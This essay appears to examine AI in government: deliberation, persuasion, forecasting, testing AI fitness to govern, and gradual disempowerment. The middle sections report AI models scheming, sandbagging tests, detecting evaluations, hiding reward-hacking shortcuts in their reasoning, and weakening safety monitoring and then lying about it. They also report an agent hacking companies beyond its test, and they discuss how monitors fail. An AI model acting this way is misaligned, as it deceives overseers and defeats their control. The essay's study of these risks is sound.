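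Deliberation also takes a lot of participants' time, even when AI mediation is inexpensive. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the limit, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a million citizens spend two hours each on a question, that takes two million hours of their time, however fast the AI is. *Habermolt* explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save that time but give up the chance for people to change one another's minds.

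*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was running it, especially if they already distrusted AI. A city that used an AI mediator to plan its AI policy might hear mainly from residents who already liked AI.

Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with what Habermas himself wanted from deliberation. A landlord and a tenant could both endorse a statement that housing should be fair and affordable and still disagree about the rent. The experiments cannot show how people would react to a compromise that cost them money, because participants did not have to live under the statements they approved. The machine is probably most useful to institutions early on, when a legislature wants to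 find out what people actually disagree about.

### Correcting false beliefs, and creating them

The conspiracy theory experiment mentioned earlier is encouraging evidence for AI as a source of facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a comparison group chatted with it about something else. By the end, about a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

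The model was told to argue against beliefs that were mostly false, so the facts supported its case. After finding in a 2024 study that the leading models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations about ordinary politics. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), they had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 issues. Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both worked largely by getting the model to present more information. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

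This result gives manipulators an advantage. A health ministry correcting a rumour about vaccines has to keep its chatbot accurate, or it will lose the public's trust when journalists check the claims. A foreign intelligence service can train only for persuasion and accept the errors. The ministry can measure accuracy separately and reject any version that becomes more persuasive by making things up, but its chatbot may then be less persuasive than the intelligence service's.

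Defenders also have some advantages. Citizens could ask an assistant they trust to check a suspicious message, and AI companies could refuse to train models for deceptive campaigns. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) proposes legislation against bad persuasion. Such a law would be hard to write, because a candidate's honest chatbot is also designed to change minds. A rule requiring campaigns to disclose when they had trained a model to persuade would be easier to enforce, at least against domestic campaigns.

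### Officials who do not use good advice

A government can buy excellent AI and still gain little from it. In the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the UK's Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial in late 2024 in which 20,000 civil servants used an AI assistant built into their office software. They said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day.

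The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation over the same months, with 1,000 licences, and found no robust evidence that the time people saved had made the department more productive. In observed tasks, staff using the assistant worked through spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without it. The 2024 assistant was much weaker than today's models, so the spreadsheet result is out of date. The gap between saving time and getting more done may last longer, because it depends on how a department organises its work. Neither trial measured whether ministers received better advice.

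Politicians may also dislike the answer. Shulman's imaginary adviser gets around this by showing leaders how a better policy serves their interests, but Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. Some of their reluctance is reasonable. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and Cotra thinks a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form. Strict rules of evidence are slow, but they let people who disagree about nearly everything accept the same result. An official who will not close an airport just because a program gives a figure of 31% is following a similar rule.

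One reply is for an AI to list its sources along with its forecast, show which assumption matters most, and identify what would change the forecast, so that officials could use the parts that meet their own standards of evidence. Another is to begin before a crisis. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for demonstrating good AI advice to governments and AI companies early. A minister whose staff have tested a system on fifty routine decisions is more likely to heed its warning about something unfamiliar. To run such tests, the staff need a version that can read confidential papers securely, since advice based only on newspapers will often repeat what they already know.

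### Questions of value

Nobody can score an answer to the question of how much privacy people should give up to catch the next pandemic early, so an AI that recommends the wrong balance between privacy and health may never be corrected, whereas a forecaster learns from each mistake. The Habermas Machine learns to predict what people will endorse, which can be unjust. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites work by Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what such a system should optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

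Institutions can reduce this problem by separating the factual parts of a decision from the value judgments. An AI might forecast that testing sewage for viruses in every city would reveal an outbreak three weeks sooner, and estimate the cost. Legislators would then decide whether those weeks were worth the money and the loss of privacy. Later events would show whether the forecast was accurate, and voters could punish legislators for a decision they disliked.

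Facts can never be fully separated from values, because somebody has to choose which facts to present. A report can influence a vote by giving the number of lives saved on page 1 and mentioning police access to the data on page 40. Legislators could ask two AI systems with different instructions to write the report, then compare what each left out. Some factual questions are as hard to check as questions of value, because the answer comes too late to help with the decision. An AI's record of forecasting car sales in 2026 is weak evidence that it is right when it says a law will prevent a coup in 2040.

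### Building trust before anyone needs it

Using AI to prepare institutions seems to require the trust it is supposed to create. Rivals who trusted the same negotiating software would already have much of the trust they need for an agreement, and voters who distrust their government have little reason to trust its AI. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Getting people to rely on the right tools will then be harder than building them.

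Rival governments could each run their own forecaster on the same public questions and compare the results, instead of sharing one system. If an American and a Chinese model separately estimated the chance of a dangerous accident at about 20%, neither government would have to rely on the other's forecast. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both models had learned from the same data or copied the same prediction market.

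People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know what results it will give. Finnveden makes this point in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, and it resembles the argument for bargaining before anyone knows who will win a race. A conservative and a socialist could both accept a fact-checker this year and promise to publish its verdicts, but agreeing would be harder after one of those verdicts was that a leader on their own side had lied.

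Published records let people check AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the forecasts of three AI companies, with their reasoning, next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. It also shows which questions have since been resolved. Readers can see when a system was confidently wrong, though an AI could build an excellent record on small questions and still be unsafe to trust with large ones.

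Wide access to AI advisers also matters. If only the heads of a few AI companies have the best advisers, that advice could help them take power. The AI Futures Project fears that these leaders' AI systems will offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A parliament with advisers of similar quality would have a better chance of noticing in time that someone was trying to take power.

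A useful forecasting record requires many questions. With 99 questions, the spring tournament measured the gap between humans and bots to within about 3.6 points either way. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,300. A government could ask many questions at once, but it would still have to wait for the events to resolve them. A ministry that started in 2027 with 50 questions a month would have enough by early 2029, when Plan A's negotiators would need forecasts that both sides believed.

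## How could people know that an AI is fit to govern?

To be fit to govern, an AI needs both competence and acceptable aims, and relying on it is safe only if people can check both. An AI with a record of a thousand accurate forecasts is probably a good forecaster, but the record does not show whether it would give honest advice about a law that restricted it, or leave office when its mandate ended.

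### Competence is easier to check than aims

People can measure some kinds of competence by timing the results. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reports that when researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to speed up the code for training a small AI model, Claude made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

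A system cannot fake the ability to speed up code, but one with bad aims can fake good ones by acting as a trustworthy system would for as long as that suits it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "scheming" when a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.

A system can also hide competence by failing tests on purpose, so a test score sets only a lower limit on what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Hidden ability matters less to a government choosing an adviser than to one estimating what the adviser could do if it turned against people.

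### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good aims

Suppose a city thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI official has good aims, and tests it by offering a bribe. An official with good aims always refuses. If one with bad aims would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of good aims to 91%. But if an official with bad aims usually recognises the test, and so refuses 95% of the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 51%.

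Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. The same collaboration found that, as reward-based training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for, or over what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. An AI health official trained this way might learn that its graders prefer short waiting lists, and take patients off the lists to shorten them.

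Tests also leave out the powers that an AI would have in office. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote that everyone would have thought the emperor Galba fit to rule if he had never ruled. Galba had governed several provinces respectably, but he lasted seven months as emperor before soldiers killed him. He had answered to Rome until he became emperor, when he no longer answered to anyone. An AI that has only given advice has likewise never held power that it could refuse to give up. Testers can simulate a coup, but they can't test whether the AI would give up control of a real army.

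### Why one in a million takes three million trials

Even if an AI never recognised a test, showing that it was very safe would take a lot of testing. Let *p* be the chance that it fails badly on any one decision. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

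(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to a government that makes 1,000 major decisions a year.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 1,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 11 days |
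| 300 | 1% | Under 4 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 3,000 years |

If the AI fails once during testing, the bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the government would need 4.7 million trials. Apollo runs each model 300 times on a test, according to the Longterm Wiki. A model that behaved well in all 300 runs could still have a failure rate of one in a hundred.

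A reasonable standard for an AI that works throughout a government is at most one disastrous decision in a million. At 1,000 decisions a day, that rate would produce a disaster about every 2.7 years. For routine work, it is feasible to gather evidence on whether an AI meets this standard. A benefits agency that handles a million claims a month could collect three million test decisions in three months by having the AI decide each claim in parallel with its staff.

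Major government decisions, such as whether to go to war, are too rare to establish an AI's reliability from its track record. The US Congress has declared war eleven times, first in 1812 and last in 1942. If an AI had advised on all eleven declarations without a serious mistake, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 24% at 95% confidence. The cases also differ so much that success in one is weak evidence of success in the next. In 1812 the US went to war with Britain, which had the world's strongest navy, and neither side had aircraft or nuclear weapons.

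Testers could simulate millions of wars instead. But if the AI recognised 99% of the simulations as tests and therefore behaved well in them, only 30,000 of three million trials would be informative, and the bound would rise to one in 10,000. If it recognised all of them, the trials would provide no bound.

Evidence that one version of an AI is fit to govern may not apply to the next. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A government that replaced its AI every six months would have to start a new track record each time, unless it had other reasons to think the new version shared the old one's aims.

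### Is this standard too strict?

Voters don't require a prime minister to pass three million trials, so it is fairer to compare an AI with human governments than with perfection. If those governments make a disastrous mistake once in every thousand major decisions, an AI could show that it was no worse by completing 3,000 trials without one. However, people have long experience of human motives, and a prime minister who orders something monstrous depends on thousands of people who could refuse to carry it out. Copies of one AI in every ministry might all fail at once for the same reason.

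Engineers offer a better objection. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving this through test flights alone would take about three billion hours, so manufacturers test the parts, work out how each can fail, and install backups that are unlikely to fail together. They can do this because they understand why wings crack and pumps seize.

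If people similarly understood why AI systems develop the aims they do, they would need far fewer trials. Apollo made understanding how these aims develop its main research priority in 2026, ahead of testing current models. It wants to learn whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. Until someone can answer those questions, people will have to decide whether to trust an AI mostly by watching what it does.

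### Google's misplaced penalty

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. They look for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

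*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report showing that, over the course of training, a model mentioned shortcuts less but did not take fewer. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

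If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end. Undisclosed shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only disclosed shortcuts would have concluded that the model was taking about a tenth fewer, although the total had risen by about a quarter.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. So the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the concealment, and developers can avoid this by not putting that pressure on it, which is Google's policy. A ministry could easily make the same mistake by rewarding its AI adviser for explanations that ministers found reassuring.

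Reading a model's reasoning also works badly if the model can control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this. Nobody knew about this ability when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

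OpenAI built these agents and could examine its own records at leisure, yet it could not tell whether the cases showed clumsiness or bad aims. A parliament investigating an AI minister would usually know less, so this uncertainty matters more for government than the number of cases does. That number gives no failure rate without the number of tasks that the agents completed properly.

*Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in May Google's Gemini went beyond a test and broke into three companies' systems. Google confirmed this in September, after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. People outside a company can't weigh evidence about its AI until they learn of it, which in this case took about four months.

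### Results that favour trust

Other results from the same period are more encouraging. Google tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, and it did not, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. According to the Longterm Wiki, training against scheming cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's models from 13% to 0.4%.

A thirtyfold reduction is large for a single technique, and it suggests that developers can influence how models behave when tempted. But 0.4% is still 4,000 times one in a million, and some of the reduction may come from models getting better at recognising tests. The Argon result has the same weakness. Both results are good reasons to use these systems for work that people can check and undo, but they are far from showing that an AI would behave well if it controlled an army.

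Even at the end of Google's run with the misplaced penalty, the model still disclosed nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so overseers had some useful information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have traditionally let outsiders test a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And the finished model may recognise that it is being tested. Hobbhahn said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

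Earlier reviews also depended on what companies chose to provide. In METR's 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and employee interviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

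Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can see for themselves what it is doing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced that month in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with evaluators from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation publishes independently within an agreed scope, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

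In Apollo's part, a four-month pilot, six people are examining whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. Less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that the evaluators might be unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo's right to explain such limits is valuable because a finding of no subversion would otherwise look much more reassuring than it should.

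Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for public regulators with legal powers, while a company can end its agreement with METR. Even legal powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect a company's decisions.

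Evaluators also face practical problems with money and security. A tester told Axios that to test a model's hacking ability properly, he would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. An evaluator that can see everything inside several AI companies will attract more skilled attackers.

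### Handoff inside AI companies

These checks assume that people still understand how a company makes its models. Apollo's 2026 report on "handoff" at the leading companies is about the possibility that people will lose this understanding because AI has taken over much of the work of developing AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, summarises it as a warning about the risks and a call for governments to get regular reports on how much of this work companies have automated.

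The share can change quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google said that it had found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole and that people remain involved in the parts AI is automating. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two companies differ or just measure differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, so Apollo's request for reports seems modest.

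If a company's current model trains and tests its next one, the new model could inherit a flaw and still pass its tests. An earlier report, listed on Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page, warned of AI systems using other AI systems in self-reinforcing loops outside human control. A government that buys the final model might find that no human has examined the evidence that its aims are good.

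### Using AI to judge AI

People will probably need AI's help to check AI systems, which act too fast and too often for humans to review everything they do. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some of the remaining agents noticed the cheating and reported it, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a solution. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before the humans had read the complaints.

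The AI agents in that experiment were quite good judges, but nobody with authority was listening to them. Using AI to judge AI makes part of the problem easier, because a monitor has a narrower job than a government and people can test its competence many times. An auditor could plant 3,000 known violations among an AI official's decisions. If the monitor caught them all, it would probably miss fewer than one in a thousand violations of the same kinds.

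However, the monitor's aims remain uncertain, and it may not catch a kind of violation that the auditor never imagined. A second monitor helps less if it shares the first one's flaws. If each misses 1% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. But if the second misses half of the violations that the first misses, both will miss one in 200.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that AI monitoring can keep people in control and that aligned systems can stay ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks that the present path would quickly lead to a loss of control, and that his plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set. A cap would at least give people time to test each generation of monitors before the monitored systems became much more capable.

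A government could also let a monitor block the governing AI's decisions without letting the monitor make decisions itself. If it wrongly blocked a payment or a new regulation, officials could review the case the next morning, and the delay would do little harm. A wrong pause during a missile attack might be as disastrous as a wrong order, so this works best for decisions that can wait. The governing AI must also be unable to override the monitor, which depends on whether people could still take back the AI's authority.

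## What happens when governments depend on AI?

Relying on AI could change how a government treats its citizens, even if the AI is competent and does what officials tell it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their society through a series of ordinary improvements in AI, without any person or machine trying to seize power.

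### Why states need their citizens

Governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that states have always needed people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police officers, and obey most laws without coercion. States built schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards who will not turn on him. Companies also depend on people as workers and customers, and most customers get their money by working.

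AI could supply most of this labour. Suppose taxes on workers bring in 80% of a government's revenue, and bad policies drive a tenth of the workers abroad. The government loses 8% of its revenue, which gives it a good reason to change the policies. If AI later does most of the work and workers' taxes bring in only 5% of revenue, the same exodus costs the government 0.5% of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and depend less on everyone else.

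Citizens could lose their power to resist a government without anyone choosing that outcome. A tax agency might replace its auditors because AI finds more fraud, an army might automate because its neighbour has, and a company might let AI pick its suppliers because its rivals save money that way. Legislators might ask AI what a law means, then how to draft one, and eventually which ones to pass. Each step may bring benefits, such as less crime and better public services. But once AI has replaced workers and police, citizens who object to what their government does can't stop it by striking, and there are no human officers who might refuse to break up a protest.

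Culture could change in the same way. Until now, an ideology that ruined all its followers would have died out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

The state could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would still have money, but they would depend on the state for it, while the state would no longer depend on their earnings. The payments in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would create this relationship. The recipients could still vote, so their influence over the state would depend heavily on elections.

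### Would people really lose control?

Elections may protect people better than this argument suggests. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. This supports building such institutions before AI does most of the work. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, so its example is only a partial test.

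The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would lose their wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control. It argues that people would still own the companies, so profits would go to human shareholders, and governments could tax any AI wages at more than 50%. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. These leaders would have every reason to prevent that, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay concludes that if AI is aligned, the more likely result is that a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power.

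If most citizens lost all influence over their government, it would make little difference to them that a few other people still had some. So the essay makes a strong case against the claim that everyone would lose control, but it largely accepts that dependence on AI could weaken democracy.

Owning shares may also protect people less than the essay suggests. English aristocrats owned much of the country's land when the Industrial Revolution began, but much of the new wealth went to people who built factories. Someone with shares in today's companies could similarly miss out on industries that do not exist yet.

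The essay adds that the problem would develop slowly, so people could respond as it appeared, with better AI help than they have now. This argument for deferral works only if people notice the problem while they still have some leverage. They might not, because the figures voters usually watch, such as growth and crime, could all be improving. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

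Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI that gave people what they would want on reflection would presumably warn them in time. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that simply follows instructions, which might help each ministry and company automate without mentioning the combined effect of these changes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that these scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The process might stall partway if, for example, the resulting disorder stopped companies from building data centres.

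### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments have already handed decisions to much simpler systems. In 2015 Australia began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. The tax records covered a whole year, so the software often spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits in the second half. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, and she would get a bill. She would have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

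Automation multiplied the mistakes because the new system could start about 20,000 reviews in a week, as many as staff had previously started in a year. By November 2019 the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

Before the scheme began, government lawyers doubted that it was legal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for another three years. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's case, the tribunal did not publish it,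 and the department avoided appeals that could have produced a public decision. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the royal commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office, which was responsible for investigating complaints about the government.

In June 2026 a court approved the largest class-action settlement in Australian history. The Robodebt scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is over three times what the scheme wrongly collected.

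The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk claims did not know why the model had flagged them. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes, and the authorities took some children into care. The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

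Correction was slow here too. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's lawyers wrote that it should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The highest administrative court kept upholding full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

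### What simple systems can teach about capable ones

Robodebt's central calculation divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and today's AI could easily have explained to the minister why this fails for people with irregular work. So these cases are weak evidence of how often a capable AI would make mistakes. They are better evidence of how officials behave when a system saves money and its victims have little political influence. Officials carried on despite warnings, and they could also have ignored the clearer warning that a more capable AI would have given.

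The old systems were safer in that their errors were easier to prove and they were easier to stop using. A Robodebt victim with her payslips could prove the error by arithmetic. If a very capable AI refused her a benefit after weighing a thousand pieces of evidence, she and the judge might need another AI to check whether the refusal was sound. Australia could stop averaging income because its staff still knew other ways to assess it.

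### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had been an assistant on the government's website. Rama promised that decisions on public contracts would pass "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

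The law gives Diella no such power. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that approved the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. An IT expert quoted in Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) saw no public evidence that Diella made decisions by itself.

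Diella is now used more as an assistant. A November 2026 video message in its voice reported more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 officially sealed documents, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Citizens can now ask for a document in ordinary language, and Diella finds the right service and helps prepare the document. At the same event, Rama presented a new public purchasing system in which AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork. Diella will keep a virtual file on each company so that bidders no longer have to collect documents, according to *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026).

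These are mostly jobs for a tool, the lowest level on the ladder of reliance. They could still affect who wins a contract. If a company's file wrongly showed an unpaid tax bill, for example, an official might reject its bid without looking further.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella, Albania's AI minister, of rigging contracts and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that nobody had been indicted by August and that the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development. Still, an AI that cannot take bribes offers little protection against corruption if the people who configure it can be bribed.

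### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a cycle in which officials delegate more to AI because human deliberation looks slow, lose the ability to do the work themselves, and eventually cannot challenge the AI's decisions. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements. The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine.

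Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused the whole drop, doctors working alone would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every thousand.

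AI use may not have caused the whole drop in adenoma detection. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The centres also became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill a finance ministry would lose by relying on AI.

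Some skills may fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. If officials are similar, they may still be able to fill in forms after years of AI help but struggle to tell when a decision makes no sense.

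### Do officials trust AI too much?

Experiments have not found that officials trust AI blindly. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, possibly because the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them wary.

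In another experiment (Selten et al., *'Just Like I Thought'*, 2023), Dutch police officers tended to follow AI recommendations that matched their own judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. This tendency would limit both the harm from a bad AI and the benefit of a good one.

These participants had little experience of the systems advising them. An official who has worked with a very accurate AI for years has less reason to stay alert. If she reviews 100 decisions a day and the AI makes one mistake in 10,000, she will see an error about once every five months. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray scans their staff check. A ministry could plant deliberately wrong decisions among the real ones and measure how many its staff caught.

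Deferring to advice is often sensible, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes it from disempowerment. Whether a user is disempowered depends partly on whether she ends up with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really her own. A minister gives up very little control by accepting an AI's flood forecast and then deciding which towns to protect. She gives up much more if she lets the AI rank the towns and no longer knows what the ranking is based on.

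### When many agencies use one model

If every agency uses the same AI, a single fault can make them all fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

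Suppose a government has 20 agencies, and each one's AI has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The table compares 20 systems that fail independently with one system shared by all the agencies.

| Agencies that fail in the same year | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 1% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 1% |
| All twenty | Practically never | 1% |

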